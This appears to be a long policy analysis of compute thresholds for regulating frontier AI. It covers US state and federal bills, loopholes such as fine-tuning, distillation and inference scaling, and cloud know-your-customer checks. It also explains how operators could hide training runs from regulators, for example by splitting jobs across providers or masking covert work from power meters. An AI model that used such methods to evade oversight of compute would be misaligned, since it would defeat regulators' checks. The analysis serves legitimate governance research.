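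An attorney general who suspected that a company's compute figure was false would find it hard to prove from public information. Epoch AI's best guess for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could fall on either side of the legal threshold. This uncertainty matters less for the biggest companies' newest models, which are so far above the threshold that no one could dispute it.

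The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. KPMG (2026) suggests that the state laws could become a national standard in practice, but that some may face a federal challenge.

### How many models are above the line?

Epoch AI's detailed list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from only 12 developers. Epoch AI suspected that another 22 might belong on the list. It estimated that two of the 33, Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26), were above 10^26 FLOP.

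The numbers have grown since then. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (plausibly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. Crowell & Moring still put the number at "only a handful" when it wrote about the new Illinois law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028.

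The count also depends on what someone treats as a separate model. Epoch AI counts the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated each released version as a new model would cover many more.

Parekh (2026) relays a *New York Times* estimate that OpenAI used nearly 10^27 calculations to train GPT-6 Astra, about 100 times the EU's threshold and about ten times the states'. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest runs will grow tenfold about every 20 months. A fixed threshold that once covered only a few leading laboratories therefore ends up covering their smaller competitors too.

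### The bills in Congress

Congress has not enacted a threshold for developers, but its members have written several bills. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reported that it kept the states' $500 million test for large developers. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to be a frontier developer at all. A startup with no sales that trained a large enough model would therefore have had no duties under the draft, though it has some under the state laws.

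The draft drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a bill that grew out of it, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's office described the bill as a national framework based on risk. The bill went further than the state laws by allowing the government to suspend a model's development or deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, said it would still override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

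Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rivals have appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three as they stood on December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much power they give the government:

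- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to check the models.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organizations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards.

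Hashim and colleagues compare the bills by these powers, not by how each bill defines the models it covers. But that definition matters more in a licensing law than in the state laws. A state threshold that is too low makes some small companies file unnecessary reports, while a licensing threshold that is too low keeps them from releasing their products until someone approves them. If the licensing threshold is too high, a dangerous model can be released without approval.

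The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require developers to keep within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is one such input, so the government could cap it rather than only use it to select which models to regulate. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time the largest training runs could be eight times as big if they keep growing at the same rate.

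### The dispute over 10^25

The threshold's level became a public dispute in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft classed models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, asked on X whether that was still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

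AI safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could have blocked only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" but promised a revision within days. Stanciuc (2026) attributes the change to the safety advocates' criticism, not Sacks's, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

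Sacks returned to the subject on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times less compute than was used to train the leading models, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on small developers. He argued that rich laboratories could easily afford these costs and might even benefit from their competitors' difficulties.

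A well-funded startup can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilization, the run takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million, and one of 10^27 would cost $1.4 billion. Epoch AI's list includes models from two startups, Inflection and Mistral, that were only just above 10^25 FLOP.

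But "most of Silicon Valley" is a big exaggeration if the law covers only companies that train such models themselves. Most AI startups build on a model that someone else trained. Even if each of the 306 models in the highest forecast for 2028 came from a different company, those companies would be a small fraction of the industry. Sacks's prediction would be more plausible if a startup that adapted a large open-weight model had to count the compute used to train the original. So the rule on modified models may matter more to small companies than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

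Lawmakers could also answer his objection by adding a revenue test, as the states have, so that small developers above the compute threshold have only light duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory can spend billions of investors' dollars on training before it sells anything, and a threshold that exempts it entirely, as the June draft would have, could miss one of the most capable models in the world.

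## What do training-compute thresholds miss?

A training-compute threshold works only if the number of operations used to train a model indicates what it can do. A developer can weaken that link by leaving some computation out of the count, reusing an older model, or moving computation from training to inference. Better algorithms weaken it for all developers, whether or not they are trying to avoid the threshold.

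### Four ways to use less training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that preserve or improve a model's abilities while keeping its training compute down. All four are ordinary engineering techniques that developers mostly use to save money, so a regulator can't easily tell when a developer is using them to evade a threshold. The estimated compute savings are rough because they come from experiments with other purposes.

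The most common technique is fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains a finished model on a smaller, specially chosen set of data. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tunes it on general data with another 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the model stays below a 10^26 threshold if the law counts only the first run. Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

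Counting every bit of fine-tuning would be impractical, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore look for the smallest amount that could add general ability. Using a scaling law, they treat a 2% fall in a model's prediction error as the smallest that is clearly more than chance. The compute needed for it is:

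0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

That is 14.4% more compute. They round it up to 15% and propose counting fine-tuning only above that level, whether the developer does it all at once or in stages.

The 15% rule would catch a second training run disguised as fine-tuning, but it would miss many gains in particular skills. The scaling law describes training on general data, and well-chosen data can produce larger gains with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show three families of models that fine-tuning improved considerably, particularly on narrow tasks, using less than 10% of the original compute. The EU's one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model is looser still. According to Out-Law News, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to trigger the duties for systemic risk.

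Model reuse can save more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of up to about ten. It includes distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In kickstarting, a new model learns a task from trained models' demonstrations and may end up outperforming them. In reincarnation, the developer uses an earlier model's training to speed up the next model's.

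A tenfold saving is closer to the top of the range than to the average. One kickstarted model matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier model, but only by a factor of two to five when the aim was to surpass it. In an experiment with language models, the best distilled models matched the others with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

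A company could also train a large teacher above the threshold, keep it secret, and sell only a smaller student distilled from it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models. A developer can usually follow either rule, since it knows which of its own models it used. An outsider would need the training records to check, and a company that had secretly copied a rival's model would have a strong motive to omit that from the records.

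The third technique, model expansion, adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model. Because part of the model is already trained, this takes 20% to 76% less compute than starting from scratch. At the top of that range, a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would shrink to just under 10^25. These figures come from experiments on small models such as GPT2-Medium, which has about a thousandth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the EU threshold for expanded models, or cut it to 2 × 10^24 FLOP to be cautious. A developer could easily report that it had expanded a model, but nobody knows how much to lower the threshold at frontier scale.

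Lastly, a developer can spend more compute on each answer, for example by having the model reason at length or try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can match one trained with about 100 times more compute. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training.

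Unlike the other techniques, inference scaling uses extra compute for every answer. Suppose a company wants a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to perform like one trained with 10^26, and needs 1,000 times the normal inference to do it. At a common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the smaller model has about 91 billion parameters, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP instead of the normal 1.8 × 10^14. The company saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training, but the extra inference uses up that saving after about 550 million answers. A chatbot with a billion users could give that many answers in a day or so. Inference scaling makes far more sense as a way around the threshold for someone who needs a few thousand very good answers, such as a team of hackers.

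### A model below the European threshold

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, combine several of these techniques. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and distilled them into one, and users can choose how long the model reasons. The smaller version, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on a little over 32 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

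V4-Flash's pre-training compute is a quarter of the EU threshold. The larger V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, which puts its pre-training compute at 9.4 × 10^24 floating-point operations, just below the threshold. Both figures leave out the later stages of training, which the EU counts. V4-Pro would cross the threshold if those stages took only 6% as much compute as pre-training. For V4-Flash, they would have to take three times as much.

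The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4-Pro and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. That puts it roughly level with the frontier in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute as 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about seven times the figure for V4-Pro.

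In July, DeepSeek updated V4-Flash. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the update as a fine-tune and reports that it raised the model's score on an index of useful tasks from 40 to 50, past V4-Pro's 44. V4-Flash therefore probably performs at least roughly as well as GPT-5, with about a twenty-sixth of the pre-training compute. The comparison is loose because it combines two sets of tests and DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how much compute the update took. But unless the later training stages used an enormous amount of compute, V4-Flash is still below 10^25 FLOP, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 405B is above it, at 3.8 × 10^25.

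Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the index, found that the model answered no more factual questions correctly after fine-tuning, though it gave fewer false answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a large gap in knowledge between the two original versions, which it attributes to the larger model's additional parameters. A threshold may therefore be a better guide to dangers that depend on a model's knowledge than to those that depend on how well it carries out a task.

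Even this simple calculation is harder to check than it should be, because the technical documentation from DeepSeek (2026) gives the number of parameters but not the number of tokens or the training compute. The token count comes from the model's Hugging Face page.

### Could inference replace training?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks inference scaling could break the whole approach. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research in which ten times more inference often helped as much as three to ten times more pre-training. He turns this into a rule of thumb:

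effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10,000 times the usual inference is four orders of magnitude. If each is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform almost like one trained with 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), while remaining well below every threshold now in law. Someone could do this for a few important tasks without paying for it on all the others.

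Ord sees plateaus as the main limit on scaling inference. Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference compute, and researchers then have to find new ones. He doubted that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times more compute. But he noted that on a reasoning test, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau.

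Simple probability explains why plateaus depend on the task. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. But this is useful only if someone can recognize the right answer. More attempts don't help if the model can never solve the problem, and a majority vote fails if the most common answer is wrong.

Longer reasoning can overcome some of these limits. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models a task as a series of skills that must each succeed. The theory reproduces an experimental pattern in which accuracy rises by about the same number of percentage points each time inference compute is multiplied by the same factor. It also explains how reasoning can give a model new abilities on tasks where making the model larger had stopped helping.

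Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives broader evidence of progress since Ord's examples. It finds that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. This suggests that developers have moved the plateaus, though the index doesn't separate the effect of inference from that of better training. The plateaus are probably furthest away for tasks with answers that are easy to check. Hacking is a worrying example, since an attack on a computer either works or doesn't. Without a laboratory, it is much harder to check whether a biological design works.

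Another part of Ord's scenario now looks wrong. He was writing when pre-training seemed to have stalled near the scale of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the *New York Times* estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, OpenAI has since trained a model with more than 40 times as much compute. Developers have scaled up inference as well as training, so thresholds still identify the leading models, but they are worse at identifying the models just behind.

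Heavy inference also limits how much damage a model can do. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights would also have to pay for that compute.

The obvious fix is to count inference as well. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any unusually high use of inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. A provider can measure inference on its own servers, but not when an open-weight model runs on someone else's. There is also no reliable way to do the conversion, because the benefit of inference differs from task to task. Ord's more basic objection is that thresholds are supposed to identify dangerous models, but this one would depend on how each person used a model, so the same model could be above the threshold at one time and below it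 at another.

Ord suggests covering models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, if their developers trained them to benefit from heavy inference. This avoids measuring use, but most leading language models are now trained this way, so the rule would amount to cutting the threshold to 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organizations that had trained a model that large by the end of 2024.

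In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) proposes using training thresholds to select which models need attention, with separate controls on inference. He reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 build on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

Developers also use inference during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which combined a neural network with a slow search through possible moves. It played thousands of games against itself and trained the network to predict the moves the search found. The improved network then made the next search stronger. A law that counts only pre-training misses such work in a language model, but the EU's broader count can include it. In a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation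 that directly contributes to changes in a released model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. This is a sensible default because developers can measure that computation from their chip records.

### Better algorithms

Even if a regulator counted everything correctly, the same amount of compute would produce more capable models each year, because researchers find better model designs, training methods and ways to select data. One study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an improvement of about 2.7 times a year. A newer estimate, based on the falling price of running open-weight models after adjusting for cheaper hardware, is 3.2 times a year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to almost 7.

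Threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate, but the uncertainty matters a great deal. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in December 2026 to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act.

| Improvement in efficiency per year | Training compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
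| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP |

The first and third rows are the ends of the range that Bengio and colleagues give. The last row is the median from a direct comparison of old and new models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Individual estimates in that comparison ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

Progress isn't steady either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and data. The gains were far smaller for models trained with little compute. So a regulator can't assume that small developers benefit as much as large ones, or that next year's improvement will resemble the average.

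Some recent gains have been fast. In September 2026, five months after releasing V4, DeepSeek described a new base model that performs on par with V4-Pro's but uses at most 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). If DeepSeek trained both on the same amount of data, the new model took a third of the compute or less. Part of the improvement came from better selection of training data.

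Whether a fixed threshold now captures the wrong models depends on its purpose. To catch every model as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model was in 2023, the threshold should have fallen to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by now. To catch models as close to the frontier as that model was then, it should have risen fourfold a year with the largest training runs, to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The second figure is about 1,700 times the first. A threshold that stays at 10^25 FLOP misses small models that have become dangerous enough to matter and captures large ones that are no longer near the frontier.

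Neither aim is obviously right. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become harmless when a better one appears, although society may have prepared for it by then. But a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 would cover a great many models. Hundreds were already above 10^23 at the end of 2024. Raising the threshold keeps the number manageable, but it means no longer guarding against the older danger.

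### Hooker's critique

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the broadest case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), before most of this evidence existed. She calls them shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

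Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores on a public leaderboard rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. These comparisons show that size alone is a poor guide to capability, but they are weaker evidence about compute thresholds because they count parameters, not FLOP. A small model can take a lot of compute to train if it is trained on enough data.

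Hooker also identifies problems that measuring compute more accurately wouldn't solve. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. A product may combine several models that are each below the threshold. And a model trained on many languages needs more compute than an equally capable one in a single language, so a fixed threshold can penalize developers for serving more people.

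The lower threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 shows how hard it is to choose a number. One protein model used six times the threshold amount of compute but did not seem clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data, which made the applicable threshold 1,000 times higher.

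Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker underrates the threshold's role as a first filter. They agree that compute predicts a model's errors, errors predict its abilities, and abilities predict its risks, each only loosely. They are also right that more efficient algorithms are natural progress and not evasion, but a regulator who fails to examine a dangerous model has the same problem in either case.

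Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Hooker is right that compute doesn't measure danger, but it does identify the most advanced models, as her critics say. Erben and colleagues roughly agree. They say the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, and recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a fixed level of ability.

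### Which repairs could work?

Hooker wants the threshold to adjust automatically, covering perhaps the top 5% or 10% of models released each year. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves with wages. But a percentile depends on which models count toward the total. Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, so a 5% threshold applied to all of them would cover more than 50,000.

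A list of the top 10 to 20 models avoids that problem, but a developer can't know before training how its model will rank. A regulator could solve this by publishing a new compute threshold each year, based on the previous year's largest runs. Developers could then calculate whether a planned run would exceed it, and the regulator's ability to check them would not change. This is the easiest fix to carry out, but it would not address V4-Flash.

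The European Commission can already change its training-compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change in April 2026, although tens more models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that lawmakers provide ways to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

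Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, whatever its own training compute. That clause, which the legislature dropped, would have captured capability gains from all four techniques and from better algorithms, but it would have required developers to predict a model's test results before training it.

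Test results are also harder to verify than a count of operations. An outside tester can repeat a test, but Heim and Koessler warn that a developer may be able to adjust a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable. A single update can also make a result out of date, as happened with V4-Flash. Tests therefore work better as a second stage than as a replacement for the threshold. Hooker's proposed index would combine compute with several tests, making it harder to manipulate than any single measure, but someone would have to choose and defend the weights.

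Regulators could also count a model's users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to do this, because some harms, such as those from a biased model, grow with the number of people affected. A provider can count its accounts, and an auditor can check the total. But the count is available only after release, and it is a poor measure of the risk from a model that one person uses to plan an attack or that a company keeps for itself.

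A separate threshold for post-training would address the growth of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, one of which would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Those limits are far stricter than any current law, but a reporting duty could also set separate thresholds for the two stages. Developers can measure post-training compute from chip-hours, just as they do for pre-training. Erben and colleagues suggest checking declared runs by comparing the compute estimated from hardware use with the compute calculated from the model. That check would work less well for post-training because no simple formula gives its compute.

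The most thorough change would be to replace per-model thresholds with one on a developer's total compute or research spending, in line with the Carnegie proposal to regulate companies. This threshold would count experiments, secret teacher models, fine-tuning and expansion, however the company divided the work. A company running 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization performs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Renting those chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost roughly $175 million, and auditors are used to checking bills of that size.

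The total should leave out compute used to serve customers, or a company that only runs other people's models would count as a frontier developer. Separating that compute from the rest would take judgment, especially when a company uses a model's answers both to serve customers and to train the next model. A company could also split its work among subsidiaries, so the law would have to add up the compute of all companies under common ownership.

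A small company that copies a strong model could still stay below the threshold. At the same rent and utilization, V4-Flash's pre-training would cost about $3.5 million. A regulator would therefore also need a capability test, at least for small developers whose models do unexpectedly well. Large developers would find it harder to disguise their total compute than the compute behind a single model, and if they rent chips, the cloud company has its own record of how many they used.

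## How can a cloud company tell who is training what?

A cloud company's records can expose an unreported training run only if the company knows both who its customer is and what the rented chips are doing. It might work out that someone has just trained a very large model but know the customer only as a shell company. Or it might know its customer well but be unable to tell whether 30,000 chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

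### Checking the customer

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) describe how identity checks on cloud customers would work. They adapt the rules that banks follow, but would check only customers that use a great deal of compute. They suggest a starting threshold of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what it took to train a model like GPT-4. Using that much compute on H100s at 40% utilization takes about 15 million chip-hours and would cost some $30 million at $2 per chip-hour, far more than most customers spend.

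Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can use a customer's bill to estimate roughly how many operations the customer ran, without looking at the customer's data. They also tend to know about big jobs in advance, because anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

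This running total overstates the compute used to train any one model, because developers also use rented chips for experiments. It may be two to four times what the final training run takes. Some customers would therefore face a check without having trained a model above the threshold, but this does little harm because so few customers are this large.

The provider would collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and a list of its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also have to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer, and record their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identification numbers. It would check all this against government registries. The customer would have to say in general terms what it wanted the compute for, and whether it planned to sublet any.

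Some warning signs are easy to check, such as whether a customer's name is on the US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American technology. Others take judgment, such as money from an unclear source, directors affiliated with research institutions in a "country of concern", large flows of data to such a country, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. Many honest researchers have such affiliations, and every frontier laboratory eventually asks for a record amount of compute, so the signs in this second group are reasons to ask questions, not to refuse service.

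The provider would report high-risk customers to the government and keep records of whom it served and whom it turned away. It would have to refuse large amounts of compute to organizations on the Entity List unless they had a license. Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, while a seller loses control of a chip once it is exported. They also want the checks to stop a rogue AI system from renting computers.

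### What the banks' experience suggests

American banks have had reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act since the early 1970s, but few complied until 1985, when regulators began enforcing them and the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks then reported far more transactions, and their customers became more evasive, breaking large sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports required for transactions above $10,000. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

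Customer checks should cost cloud companies far less than they cost banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. But banks have millions of customers, while only a small number of companies rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Those companies also pay cloud providers a great deal, so even a $100,000 investigation would add only about 0.3% to a $30 million bill.

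Spending on banks' customer checks is not evidence that the checks work, and Egan and Heim give no figure for how much money laundering the checks stop. The history they recount shows that penalties make banks file reports, but not that the reports catch skilled criminals.

Shell companies, which exist mostly on paper and can hide their real owners, are the most worrying part of the comparison. They have made enforcement harder for FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. FinCEN responded with a rule requiring companies registered in the United States to disclose who controls them, starting in January 2024. Egan and Heim hoped the rule would also make it harder to fool cloud companies. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so an American shell company no longer has to tell the government who its foreign owners are.

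A cloud company would therefore have to investigate its customers itself. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing Through the Cloud* that it copy the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Such checks are realistic for a few dozen large customers. They would probably expose a careless front company, but could miss one that a government had set up with real offices, staff and a plausible business plan.

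### The proposed rule of January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the rule that Executive Order 14110 had called for. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers' large training runs.

Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal covered foreign customers of any size, including someone renting a single server for a website, because it was also meant to deter hackers. Another difference was that it left out American customers, however large, so a foreign developer that rented its chips through an American front company might have avoided the check.

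Critics objected mainly to the breadth of the checks. Heim and colleagues report complaints that checking every foreign customer would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive. Heim and colleagues would focus the checks on customers with enough compute for frontier AI, and would include American customers.

The rule is still a proposal, with no recorded action since April 2024. The duty to report training runs lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the order behind it. But the duty to identify foreign customers rests on an order Trump issued in 2021, so the Commerce Department could still finalize that part. The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips is a separate measure under export-control law.

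In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) treats the 2023 order as a working precedent for identity checks and as proof that reporting by cloud companies is feasible. This is too generous, because no cloud company ever had to check or report its foreign customers under the order.

### What a cloud company can do with what it knows

Identifying customers is only part of what a provider could do for a regulator. Heim and colleagues describe four roles:

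- As a securer, the provider protects the customer's model weights and data from theft. Good commercial security stops most opportunists but probably not a government's hackers.
- As a record-keeper, it keeps information on who rented which chips and when, so that investigators can trace a model after something goes wrong.
- As a verifier, it actively checks who its customers are and whether their jobs match what they have declared.
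- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

Record-keeping is the easiest task because providers already keep records for billing. Enforcement against an account is also easy because the provider controls the machines. For example, a provider could refuse access to its chips until the developer proves it has notified the government of a large training run. But the provider can't block one particular model without inspecting the customer's code.

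A provider's check is most useful when the provider is independent of the developer. Google trains its models on its own chips, so its cloud records are no more independent than its own report as a developer. Amazon and Microsoft have close financial ties with Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't own them. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Egan and Heim also propose that companies with large computing clusters monitor their own use.

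### How many chips does a large run take?

The simplest way to find a large training run is to look for customers with enough chips to carry one out. At 40% utilization, one H100 does this much work in a day:

(9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The older A100 needs about 9.3 million. A customer can use more chips for less time or fewer chips for longer:

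| Length of the run | H100s needed | A100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 98,000 | 309,000 |
| 90 days | 33,000 | 103,000 |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 52,000 |
| 365 days | 8,000 | 25,000 |

Heim and colleagues give a higher figure, around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. By the formula above, about 38,000 would be enough at that utilization. Either way, the order is too big for a provider to overlook. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a customer using 33,000 H100s would trigger the 50% warning on day 45 and the 80% warning on day 72.

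The bill gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, because the customer may have trained several small models, served users or left the chips idle. For a closer estimate, a provider can read the chips' built-in counters of instructions carried out, or measure how much data moves through their memory. Heim and colleagues also want providers to track the speed of the customer's cluster. A customer who splits a job among several providers can make the total at each one look harmless, but a very fast cluster would still stand out.

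Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that electricity use is a weak check on these estimates when the operator is dishonest. Although every operation takes energy, the amount depends on the chip's voltage and on the format and values of the numbers, all of which the operator controls. The operator can therefore save energy on its declared work and use that energy for hidden work.

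Calculations based on measurements of A100s showed that, in the worst case, a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler number format, which the chip handles twice as fast. A schedule designed to draw the same energy as honest work hid at least 41%. If the inspector could also repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9%. A cloud company doesn't depend on the meter in this way because it knows how many chips it rented to a tenant. The weakness matters more to a government checking a company that owns its data centers.

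### Telling training from inference

A customer with 33,000 H100s might be serving a popular chatbot rather than training a model. The provider can usually tell which without reading any code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and learned that they often already collect the relevant information to keep their machines running efficiently.

| What the provider can observe | What it suggests | Can the customer disguise it? |
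|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and the links between them | Tens of thousands with fast links suggest large-scale training | Hardly, because it is in the order |
| Hours of use | Limits how large a run could be | Hardly, because it is in the bill |
| Traffic between machines | Training follows regular patterns | Yes, at some cost in speed |
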